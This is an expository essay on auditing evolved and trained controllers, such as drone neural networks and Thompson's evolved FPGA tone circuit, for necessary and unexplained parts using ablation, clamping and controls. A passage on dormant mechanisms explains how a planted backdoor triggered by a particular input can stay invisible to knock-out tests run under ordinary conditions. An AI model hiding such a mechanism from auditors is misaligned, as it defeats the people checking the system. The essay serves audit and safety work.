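# Auditing evolved and learned controllers for hidden necessary parts

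## What the audit looks for

A controller is a system that turns sensor readings into actions. A wall thermostat is one, and so is the software that keeps a drone level by adjusting its motors many times a second. Engineers design most controllers by hand and can say what each component is for. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also produced controllers by automatic search, in which a computer tests candidate designs, keeps the ones that perform well and varies them. The resulting controller may perform well even though nobody, including the people who ran the search, can explain how it works.

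Before deployment, an auditor wants to know which parts of such a controller are needed for its normal behaviour and whether it contains an unwanted mechanism. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Experiments can often settle, within stated limits, which parts are needed, but inspecting the finished controller cannot in general settle whether it contains an unwanted mechanism.

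### How evolution and training build a controller

An evolutionary search starts with a population of random designs, scores each one on the task, and replaces the worst with mutated or recombined copies of the best. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Their algorithm could add and remove neurons and connections and change connection strengths. Networks survived based only on their game score. The winner averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

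Training usually starts from a fixed layout. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The units between input and output are the hidden units. In reinforcement learning the network acts in a simulator, a formula turns each moment of the outcome into a reward, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards values that earn more of it. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained networks to fly quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with this reward:

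$$r = -\|\mathbf{p}\| - 0.2\,\arccos(1-|q_z|) - \|\mathbf{a}_t-\mathbf{a}_{t-1}\| + 1.5 - 100\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{flight ended early}]$$

The terms penalise distance from the target, orientation error and abrupt changes in the motor commands, then add a bonus for staying in the air and subtract 100 for leaving the permitted range of position and speed. They all concern the flight rather than any unit or weight, so the procedure has nowhere to record what a particular unit or weight is for.

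Functions that nobody specified can appear in this way. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 such networks, one per simulated quadrotor, then trained a single small network, with 16 hidden units and 2,084 parameters, to imitate them all. They did not train it to estimate a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio, which measures how strong the motors are for the drone's weight, but a linear formula fitted to the network's hidden values predicted that ratio closely (R² of 0.949). They found this only because they looked for that particular quantity.

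The running example is an imaginary drone flown by a frozen neural network, one whose weights no longer change, with 100 hidden units. The drone fails in 0.1% of simulated flights. The network's size is ordinary. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses a flight network with two hidden layers of 64 units and reports an evaluation of 100 ten-second trials. An auditor would learn little about the imaginary drone from 100 flights, because at its failure rate about nine in ten such series would contain no failures.

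### What makes a part necessary

A part is any piece that the auditor treats as a unit, such as a neuron, a weight, a connection, a layer or a logic cell on a chip. To knock out a part, the auditor replaces its output with a value that carries no information about the present input, then measures the behaviour. Network researchers call this ablation, and hardware engineers call it clamping a cell. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to neuroscientists' use of lesions, in which they infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it.

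A necessary part is one whose knock-out worsens a stated behaviour by more than a stated tolerance, under stated conditions. Let S be a score for the behaviour, D the operating conditions (the range of inputs, environments and hardware states for which the audit makes its claim), v the replacement value and τ the tolerance. Part p of controller C is necessary if

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\,[S(C)] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\,[S(C_{p\leftarrow v})] > \tau$$

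where the E stands for an average over D. The auditor chooses all four quantities, and a change in any of them can reverse the verdict.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) includes a toy network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts feed an exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Part v₁ passes on x₂; v₂ and v₃ each pass on x₁; v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁⊕x₂; and v₆ computes x₂⊕x₂, which is always 0. Equal pairs cancel, so the output equals x₂.

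Suppose that the output should equal x₂, that all four input combinations are equally common, that the tolerance is 25% errors and that the replacement value is 0. Knocking out v₂ turns the output into x₁⊕x₂, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1, or half the time. So v₂ is necessary. Part v₆ is not, since its output was 0 already. Now change one choice at a time:

| Choice changed | New setting | What the knock-out does | New verdict |
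|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output need only change whenever x₂ changes | Without v₂ it still does | v₂ is not necessary |
| Tolerance | 50% errors | Without v₂ exactly 50% are wrong | v₂ is not necessary |
| Operating conditions | x₁ is always 0 | v₂ was giving 0 anyway | v₂ is not necessary |
| Replacement value | 1 in place of 0 | With v₆ held at 1, every output is wrong | v₆ is necessary |

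The same thing happens in larger systems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed transistors one at a time from a simulated 1970s processor and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording point out that these transistors are not specialised for a game, because transistors implement simple functions such as addition. They looked specialised because the experiment used games as the behaviour to measure.

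The replacement value is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose one hidden unit in the drone's controller outputs a steady 0.8 throughout normal flight, and later units depend on that constant. Replacing the 0.8 with zero would make the drone tilt, but replacing it with the unit's own average would change nothing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the options: zero, added noise, the average, or a value recorded on another input. They compared seven published studies of circuits in language models (a circuit is a subset of parts that researchers claim produces a given behaviour) and found that no two used the same procedure. Their tests showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on such details.

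That does not always happen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its zero-value experiments with averages, and its conclusions held. For the drone, the average is probably the better default because it removes a unit's response to its inputs but keeps any constant the rest of the network depends on. An auditor who tries only zero cannot tell these two contributions apart.

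Removing any large group of parts reduces a network's capacity, even if the group had nothing to do with the task. Li and Subramani control for this by also removing a random group of the same size and composition. They subtract the accuracy without the chosen group from the accuracy without the random one, then divide by the intact network's accuracy. An auditor who knocks out twenty of the drone's units together needs a similar control.

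The choice of what counts as a part can change the result. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game player, silencing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did little harm, but cutting just one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single cut.

### Necessary parts and explained parts

A part is unexplained if there is no tested explanation of what it contributes, even if there is a plausible guess. Some necessary parts are explained and others are not, and the same is true of unnecessary parts.

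The loop on neuron 0 is both necessary and explained. Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input −4 activates it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrides the other actions, the player freezes and the score collapses. The connection from input −4 is equally well explained but unnecessary, since cutting it alone had no particular effect. The same explanation covers the puzzle of neuron 0, because cutting the loop and the input together restores the score.

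The best-known example of a necessary but unexplained part comes from an evolved circuit that tells two tones apart. Several of its cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet the output became unreliable when the experimenters clamped them.

Parts that are neither necessary nor explained are common in evolved controllers. The networks in *Autonomous Multirobot Excavation for Lunar Applications* (2017) steer digging robots, and most of their decision and motor neurons stayed inactive and matched no behaviour that the researchers could identify. *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* (2020) describes a drone-landing network with 20 hidden neurons, of which only one was effectively active. These neurons communicate by firing pulses, so one that never fired during the recorded landings had an output of zero, and knocking it out would not have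 changed those landings. It could still affect landings under other conditions.

Showing that a part is necessary does little to explain what it does. Li and Subramani searched language models for the large building blocks that matter most to each of six tasks. With one of their two search methods, removing the blocks found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the blocks found for other tasks. Much the same blocks turned up for every task, so finding them reveals little about how the model does any one of them.

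### Dormant mechanisms

A dormant mechanism affects behaviour only under conditions that the tests did not include. For example, suppose the toy network is cut down to v₁ and v₂, so that it outputs x₂⊕x₁. If x₁ is 0 in every test, the output stays correct when v₂ is knocked out, and the auditor correctly records v₂ as unnecessary under the tested conditions. But without v₂, every output is wrong when x₁ is 1.

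In the drone, the equivalent might be five hidden units that respond only when the position reading jumps in a way that no simulated flight contained. Their outputs stay constant during the tests, so replacing them with their averages has no effect. The search for necessary parts therefore groups these five units with the harmless leftovers of training. They may be useful, for instance in recovering from a sensor fault, or they may be an accident of training. They may also be a backdoor, a dormant mechanism that somebody planted and knows how to activate with a particular input. An auditor would like to establish what aviation assurance calls innocuity, which means that anything the intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

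An auditor also can't rule out a part just because the drone needs it every second, since a dormant mechanism can use some of the same units that control ordinary flight.

How far an auditor can look depends on access. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit adds every weight and internal value. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that white-box access, together with documents and data from development, allows much closer scrutiny. The two positions are compatible. An auditor can count the drone's failures with black-box access, but needs access to the inside of the network to knock out a unit.

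### Tests that destroy nothing, and where the system ends

A destructive test permanently alters or endangers the controller to be deployed, or the machine it controls. With software, an auditor can usually avoid this by testing a copy of the weights, which is as good as the original. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026) switched off modules of trained robot controllers only during evaluation and left the learned weights unchanged. It ran the intact and lesioned versions on matched trials with the same motor noise, so that chance differences between trials could not be mistaken for an effect of the lesion. An auditor can likewise make a hundred copies of the drone's network, disable a different unit in each, and run them in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware.

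Auditors can test less on hardware and in real flights. If a circuit depends on the physical quirks of one chip, loading the same configuration onto a second chip does not copy it, and experiments on the original risk damaging the only working specimen. Aircraft can crash during tests. Eschmann and colleagues flew their network on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. They pushed five of the smallest, all under 45 grams, past the speed at which the drones could still follow a figure of eight. They held back with the larger ones, so the top speeds they report for those are not necessarily the limits.

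Whether a software copy is a true copy depends on where the auditor draws the boundary of the system, because in practice a controller includes more than its weights. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues train a network in a simulator, convert it to another file format, build it together with the open-source autopilot PX4 and load the result onto the flight computer, where the network replaces the autopilot's usual chain of controllers. Each of these steps can make the controller that flies different from the one the auditor examined. PX4's documentation page, *Neural Networks*, labels the module experimental and recommends training a new network for any vehicle other than the one frame it was made for.

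Eschmann and colleagues found such a difference. The same network flew all of their drones, but some bobbed slowly up and down. These drones received their velocity readings directly from an external motion-capture system, and the team suspected a communication delay. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. An audit of the weights alone, with perfect readings, would have missed the problem.

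For the imaginary drone, the boundary could enclose only the weights, or it could also include the code that scales the readings and limits the motor commands, the flight computer's chip, and the sensors. A narrow boundary makes knock-outs easy and repeatable, but the auditor must specify whatever is left outside it as an operating condition. If the sensors are outside, the auditor must state the levels of delay and noise in the readings at which the list of necessary parts holds.

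## An evolved circuit with necessary parts that were not connected

Adrian Thompson evolved the circuit with the disconnected cells in an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. The story is probably the most retold in the field, and most versions get some of it wrong. The original papers are more useful to an auditor because Thompson searched systematically for the cells the circuit needed and reported how badly it worked without some of them.

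### The task and the search

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit is set by loading a string of bits. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule such as AND, and send the result on in any direction. It can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through at the same time. The settings for the 100 cells took up 1,800 bits. No setting of those bits can damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

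The circuit had one input and one output. It had to hold its output at 5 volts during one tone and at 0 volts during the other. The tones were square waves (signals that jump between a high and a low level) of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. This would be easy with a clock, the regular pulse that sets when the parts of an ordinary digital chip update, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any timing component outside the chip. Many people told him the circuit would not work. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

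The search began with 50 random strings of bits. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the output:

$$\text{fitness} \propto \Big|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\Big|$$

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst, S₁ and S₁₀ are the two sets of five bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants. Thompson set the constants so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Like the drone reward in the previous section, the formula depends only on outward behaviour, and it does not specify which tone should give the high output.

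The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from selected parents, with some recombination and an average of 2.7 flipped bits each. At five seconds per test, testing 5,000 generations of 50 circuits takes about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks.

The best of the initial random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. At generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in the oscilloscope photograph, though occasional spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000 and analysed the best circuit from that generation.

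The odd waveforms arose because the search did not have to follow designers' timing rules. A logic cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Designers' rules give the output time to reach one of those levels. Without such rules, the search could also use whatever the transistors did before then.

### Finding the cells that the circuit needed

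Thompson first traced every wiring path that led to the output and removed the cells and wires that were not on any of them. To be cautious, he counted an input as a possible influence even if the cell's logical rule ignored it, because nobody knew how these cells behave in feedback loops without a clock. About half of the cells and wires remained.

Tracing the wiring diagram shows which cells could matter, so Thompson tested which ones did by clamping their outputs. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a random constant (0 or 1) and measured the fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program restored the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. It then picked another cell. The aim was to find the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without affecting the behaviour. Because the program tried both constants, it could rule out a cell that contributed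 only a steady 1.

The automatic search went wrong in the top-left corner. Fitness measurements are noisy, and clamping any one of several cells there lowered the score by too little for the program to detect, even though its tests were longer than those used during evolution. The program therefore kept each clamp, and together they made the circuit noticeably worse. Suppose, for illustration, that noise hides any loss below 0.5% and that eight cells are worth 0.2% each. A program that compares each score only with the previous one will accept all eight clamps and lose 1.6%. Thompson dealt with these cells by hand. He ran the automatic search several times for guidance, then watched the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp, looking for rare spikes.

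That left 32 cells. Some of them, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output. The tracing step had already excluded these cells, but clamping them made the circuit perform worse.

Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or making it slightly slower to switch when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right degraded operation severely. No neighbouring cell used that cell's own result, but two working connections ran through it.

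Thompson could only suggest how the grey cells affected the rest of the circuit. He thought they probably interacted very locally with the components next to them, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

An auditor who had relied on the wiring diagram to list the necessary cells would have included some that the circuit did not need, which is only a nuisance, and missed some that it did need. Missing a necessary part is much less likely with the imaginary drone's network, as long as the auditor treats it as software. A program that computes the network's output carries out only the multiplications and sums in its file, so a unit with no path to the output can at most change how long the calculation takes, not its result. If the audit also covers a physical chip whose analogue behaviour matters, the list of connections may be incomplete.

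### Heat, cold and a different patch of silicon

The circuit can measure time only against the physical behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C the finished circuit had a wide margin for error. It output a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz, and switched rapidly for tones in between. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. He also loaded the final population into another 10 × 10 region of the same chip.

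| Condition | Behaviour of the evolved circuit |
|---|---|
| Within the 10 °C range used during evolution | Perfect |
| 43.0 °C | The 10 kHz output drops briefly to 0 volts now and then |
| 23.5 °C | The 1 kHz output jumps briefly to 5 volts now and then |
| Another region of the same chip | Fitness falls by about 7% |
| Another chip of the same type | Performance is worse |

The last row comes from later work by Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, who give no figure for the loss.

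None of these changes made the circuit fail completely. After the move across the chip, another member of the same population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, the best circuit again lost fitness, but another one worked perfectly.

Even a 7% loss is awkward for an auditor, because it means that the list of 32 cells is specific to one region of one chip at roughly one temperature. Clamping is harmless, since reloading the original bits undoes it. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He warned that this might not work.

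### What Thompson and Layzell found

Thompson and Layzell published a further analysis in 1999. They first assumed provisionally that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram had three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, and part C was a loop that held the output steady.

The diagram revealed that a chain of gates breaks all the loops in A and B whenever the input is high, although nobody had asked for this behavior. An AND gate can break a loop, for example, because a 0 on one input makes its output 0 whatever arrives at the other. Every gate in A and B settles to a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and keeps it until the input goes low. The output changes only then, and within 200 nanoseconds it reaches the right level for the length of the high pulse that just ended.

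So the circuit measures the length of a pulse, although none of its gates does anything while the pulse lasts. The pulses last 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone. (The online text of the 1999 article prints these as 500 ms and 50 ms, which must be a slip, since a full cycle at 1 kHz takes only 1 ms.)

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to a pin one at a time, observed at least one from every loop, and saw no activity. Routing a signal out sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, so they relied on the cases in which it still told the tones apart. They also built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it registered nothing. Layzell's *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*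 (1998) lists the difficulty of getting at internal signals as one of the drawbacks of commercial FPGAs for this kind of research and describes a separate test platform.

Thompson and Layzell then simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and built a copy from separate small chips with similar relative delays. Neither version could distinguish the tones. Both lacked something in the original chip that carries information about the pulse length. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, self-heating and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two states.

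They found another clue in the history of the search by comparing the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams, but the mutations had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. Thompson had therefore been right to keep unused inputs when he traced the paths.

Thompson and Layzell understood the rest of the mechanism much better. When the pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse was. B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. The delays on the connections from A to B and C are critical, and every grey cell is either right next to those connections or part of them. When they varied these delays in a simulation, the effect was similar to disturbing the grey cells.

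They concluded that the grey cells fine-tune the delays. This is a good explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect, consisting of the cells' location and a similar result in simulation. They do not report measuring a delay before and after a clamp, or say how a cell physically alters the signal beside it. In the terms of the previous section, the grey cells went from unexplained to largely explained, but the source of the timing, on which the whole circuit depends, stayed unexplained.

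### Does the reset rule out long-term misbehaviour?

Thompson and Layzell wanted to know whether anyone could use such a circuit in a real product. They worried, among other things, that even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour with no outside cause. The tests in an evolutionary search are too short to reveal this, and each of Thompson's lasted only five seconds.

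They argued that this was highly unlikely here because the circuit returns to a fixed logical state every time the input goes high, which happens a thousand times a second with a 1 kHz tone. It therefore cannot drift slowly into a malfunction.

The argument is strong evidence against a fault that builds up inside the loops of A and B over minutes or days. Such a fault would have to survive thousands of resets, and the logic diagram, power readings, internal signals and simulation all indicate that the reset takes place. An auditor can use the same kind of argument to set limits on a whole circuit's behavior without explaining every part.

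However, the reset does not clear everything. Some physical quantity must change during the pulse while none of the gates are switching, or the circuit could not measure the pulse. Nobody has identified this quantity, so it is unknown whether it starts afresh with each cycle or can also build up slowly over many. If it is charge on a stray capacitance that settles within a millisecond, slow build-up is of little concern, but that explanation was only a guess.

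Part C also carries information from one cycle to the next, because the output holds its level through the high half of the input. A wrong level would last at least until the next pulse ended. That may not matter for a circuit that recognises tones, but it could if the output controlled a valve.

If the input stopped going high, for instance because a broken wire left it low, no reset would occur. The loops in part A could then oscillate, and the steadiness of the output would depend on part C alone.

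A reset does not protect against thermal drift, noise or the ageing of components, which Thompson and Layzell list as threats to long-term stability. The chip in the cold laboratory reset on every cycle and still made mistakes.

The argument also applies only to the passage of time under familiar inputs. It gives no assurance about how the circuit would respond to an untried pattern of pulses, since one unusual pulse could produce a wrong output within a single cycle. "Highly unlikely" therefore fairly describes only the risk of spontaneous change while a normal tone is playing at a normal temperature.

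### How retellings changed the story

Damn Interesting's popular account, *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), says that the circuit used 37 of its 100 cells, that five of them were disconnected, and that disabling any one of the five left the circuit unable to tell the tones apart. Thompson gives the total as 32. He shades the disconnected cells grey on a diagram but doesn't state their number in the text, so 37 may come from adding five grey cells to a total that already included them.

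The claim that each of the five was vital matters more to an auditor. Thompson found that clamping a top-left grey cell did only slight damage, and he reports severe damage for just one cell. Several of the necessary parts were so hard to detect that the automatic search missed them, whereas someone who knew only the popular version would expect clamping any necessary part to cause total failure.

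Damn Interesting also suggests that the five cells most likely acted through magnetic flux. Thompson had raised electromagnetic coupling as one possibility, but by 2007 there was a better account of what the cells did: they adjusted delays. They may still do this electromagnetically. The popular version leaves out the deeper mystery of how the circuit measures time.

Researchers have simplified the story too. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who work on artificial evolution, the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. But it worked perfectly over a range of 10 °C and made occasional errors somewhat outside it. The same account says Thompson disabled the disconnected elements because he assumed they would have no effect. But the 1997 paper describes a search that tested each clamp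 and undid it if performance fell, which is how he found the grey cells.

### An evolved robot controller

The tone circuit is a discriminator, which classifies a signal without influencing what it receives next. A controller's output does affect its later inputs, so even a tiny controller is harder to analyse.

Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit that *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995) describes as the first evolved hardware controller for a real robot. The robot had two wheels, stood 63 cm high, and carried one sonar pointing left and one pointing right. It had to stay away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. The sonar echoes went straight into a small memory chip, and the memory's output drove the motors. Evolution set 32 bits of memory, the speed of a clock, and whether each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

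During the search, the robot's wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and generated matching sonar echoes, with realistic noise. Each controller had four 30-second trials from different starting positions, and its fitness was the worst of the four scores. The robot performed very well after 35 generations, and the behaviour carried over to the real arena.

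Thompson then drew a complete diagram of one of these controllers. It showed only four states, one for each combination of the left and right motors being on or off, and the sonar signals that moved the controller between them. He found that the diagram agreed with the robot's behaviour, but that predicting the behaviour from the diagram would have been very difficult. The controller's clock ran at 9 Hz and the sonars fired independently at 5 Hz, so whether an echo was present at a clock tick was partly a matter of chance. Each movement of the robot also changed the next echo.

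The tone circuit and the robot controller were hard to understand because their diagrams were incomplete, the first omitting a physical effect and the second the room the robot moved through. An auditor who disables one of the robot's memory bits has to let the robot, or a good simulation of it, keep moving, because recorded sonar signals would not include the echoes that the altered robot would receive.

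The same paper describes a third circuit, which existed only in simulation, so its diagram left out no physical effects. Thompson evolved a network of 100 simulated logic gates to produce a slow, regular oscillation. After 40 generations, its output was about 4,500 times slower than that of the best random network. All the connected gates contributed, and he could not identify any smaller group with a meaningful function of its own. When he changed the gates' delays, the network again behaved much as it had in the first generation. A list of this circuit's necessary parts would include the whole circuit, which may be a more common difficulty than necessary cells that are disconnected.

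### Recent attempts to revive the experiments

Work of this kind largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip. The manufacturer had published what each of the chip's configuration bits did, but manufacturers kept that information secret for later FPGAs. The work became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

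Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first checked how much nominally identical chips differ. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips in the same room, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz.

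At 62 °C, the oscillator's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and it recovered once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, it gave no output for several minutes, until it had nearly warmed up. These failures are much worse than Thompson's 7%, but the comparison is loose because Whitley and colleagues evolved a different circuit on a different chip, and its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz even on the chip where it had evolved.

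They did not repeat the clamping search. To keep the evolutionary search manageable, they prevented cells from routing signals across themselves. Thompson's bottom-right cell did this, so their set-up would have made that kind of grey cell less likely. They also used only one of the eight logic elements in each cell and noted that the seven idle ones might still help or hinder evolution. An auditor of such a chip would have to treat the idle elements as parts too.

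At that time they were still working on the tone discriminator. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports replicating Thompson's experiment on an iCE40 and evolving a working discriminator. Its set-up loads more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier ones. Faster loading should also help an auditor, since a clamping search has to load a new configuration for every cell it tests.

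Others have applied evolution to more practical tasks. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved the logical rules of clockless FPGA networks. They report that this improved accuracy on an image-classification task by about 30%, at more than three million samples per second. *Evolution at the Edge* (2025) applies evolution to combustion engine control, with networks trained in simulation and then run on the physical engine.

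## How training and selection make a part necessary without a clear role

Thompson's grey cells mattered because of physical side effects in the chip. The imaginary drone's network has no such side effects when it runs as software, but some of its units can still be necessary even though no designer would have included them. A harmless change can leave one part compensating for a fault in another. Training can also adjust units until they cancel each other's errors, or make a part store a constant that the rest of the network needs. Each of these produces a different result in a knock-out experiment.

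### Dependence without improvement

Living cells contain much machinery that looks more complicated than its job requires. In 1999 the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed an explanation called constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary clock. A powered central gear drives the gears that move the hands. The clock then gains an extra gear with its own power source, which changes nothing because the clock was already running. Later the central gear loses its power, and the clock keeps going because the extra gear now drives it. Removing the extra gear would now stop the clock, even though adding it never made the clock keep better time.

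The part that covers a fault has to come before the fault. The fault then does no harm when it appears, so selection does not remove it and it can spread by chance, most easily in a small population. Once the fault has spread, selection preserves the covering part, because any descendant that loses that part suffers from the fault.

Such dependence is more likely to grow than to disappear, because many different mutations can add another fault but only a reversal of the original fault restores independence (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025, *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*). Suppose 20 mutations would deepen the dependence, one would undo it, and all 21 are equally likely. The next of these mutations to occur then has a 20 in 21 chance of deepening it. In some systems the bias can instead favour simplicity, and neutral change then removes parts.

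Biologists have reconstructed one case in the laboratory. Fungal cells have a pump that moves protons across a membrane. The pump includes a ring of proteins, which once contained two kinds, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi the ring now contains a third, Vma11, which began as a duplicate of Vma3. The pump fails if any of the three is missing. Someone who knew only this would probably guess that Vma11 had improved the pump.

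Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, reconstructed the ancestral proteins and tested them in yeast. The protein from before the duplication could fill the positions of both Vma3 and Vma11. After the duplication, each copy lost the ability to fit some positions, and the losses were complementary. They found that one historical mutation from each lineage is enough to make the ring need both copies, with no apparent new function. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes at least eight other similar duplications.

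Doolittle (2012) notes in *A ratchet for protein complexity* that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage from the change, though he considers neutrality the most justifiable default. The wider theory also has critics.

A spare copy does not always end up necessary. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes two outcomes when parts overlap: mutations disable one part, or they damage both until the organism needs the two together. In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, bacteria with two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein tolerated mutations better than bacteria with one, but one copy apparently soon stopped working.

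These demonstrations come from cells, so extending them to controllers is an inference, but the conditions also occur in evolutionary searches. Thompson's population had only 50 members, measurement noise hid small losses, and mutation continued for about 900 generations after the best circuit had stopped visibly improving. Dependence could have built up during that time without changing the score.

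An auditor with saved copies of earlier generations can test for this by repeating the ring experiment. The auditor replaces two present-day parts with the single ancestral part they both descend from, then measures the controller's behaviour. If the controller works as well as before, the second part became necessary without improving anything. A failure is harder to interpret, since the rest of the controller may have changed too much for the old part to fit. Without saved copies, the auditor can only note that two necessary parts share a job that one part could do.

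### Units that correct each other

Gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, changes all the weights together. It moves each weight in the direction that reduces the whole network's error, given the current values of the other weights. It does not require each unit to be right by itself.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose that two units both receive x, that the output is w₁x + w₂x, and that the output should equal x. For x = 1, the squared error and its gradients are

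$$L=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=w_1+w_2-1$$

The two gradients are equal, so training changes both weights by the same amount and keeps the difference between them constant. If they start at 2.5 and −2.5, training stops at 3 and −2. The output is exactly right, but one unit contributes three times the correct output and the other subtracts the excess, where a designer would have used a single weight of 1.

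Knocking out the unit with weight 3 leaves an output of −2x, which has the wrong sign, and knocking out the other leaves 3x. Both units are therefore necessary under any reasonable tolerance, but neither unit's role can be described without mentioning the other, a situation researchers call co-adaptation.

The sign of co-adaptation is that removing two parts together does less harm than removing either one alone. In the example, the error is 3x or 2x after a single removal but only x after both. Fakhar and Hilgetag's game player behaved this way when they cut both the loop on neuron 0 and the input that the loop counteracted. Mutual correction therefore does occur in controllers, although this one was evolved rather than trained with gradients.

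*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports a related effect in small networks trained to choose between two ways of answering, depending on a condition. In four of five networks, ablating selected components made the network answer one way regardless of the condition, and none of the tested ablations made it always answer the other way. In the fifth network, ablating one set of components produced one of these failures, and ablating a larger set that included it produced the opposite failure. The damage therefore need not grow steadily as an auditor removes more parts. This reversal occurred in only one network, and the experimenters picked the clearest result from two or three sets of components, so it is evidence that such reversals are possible, but not of how common they are. It also does not establish that co-adaptation was the cause.

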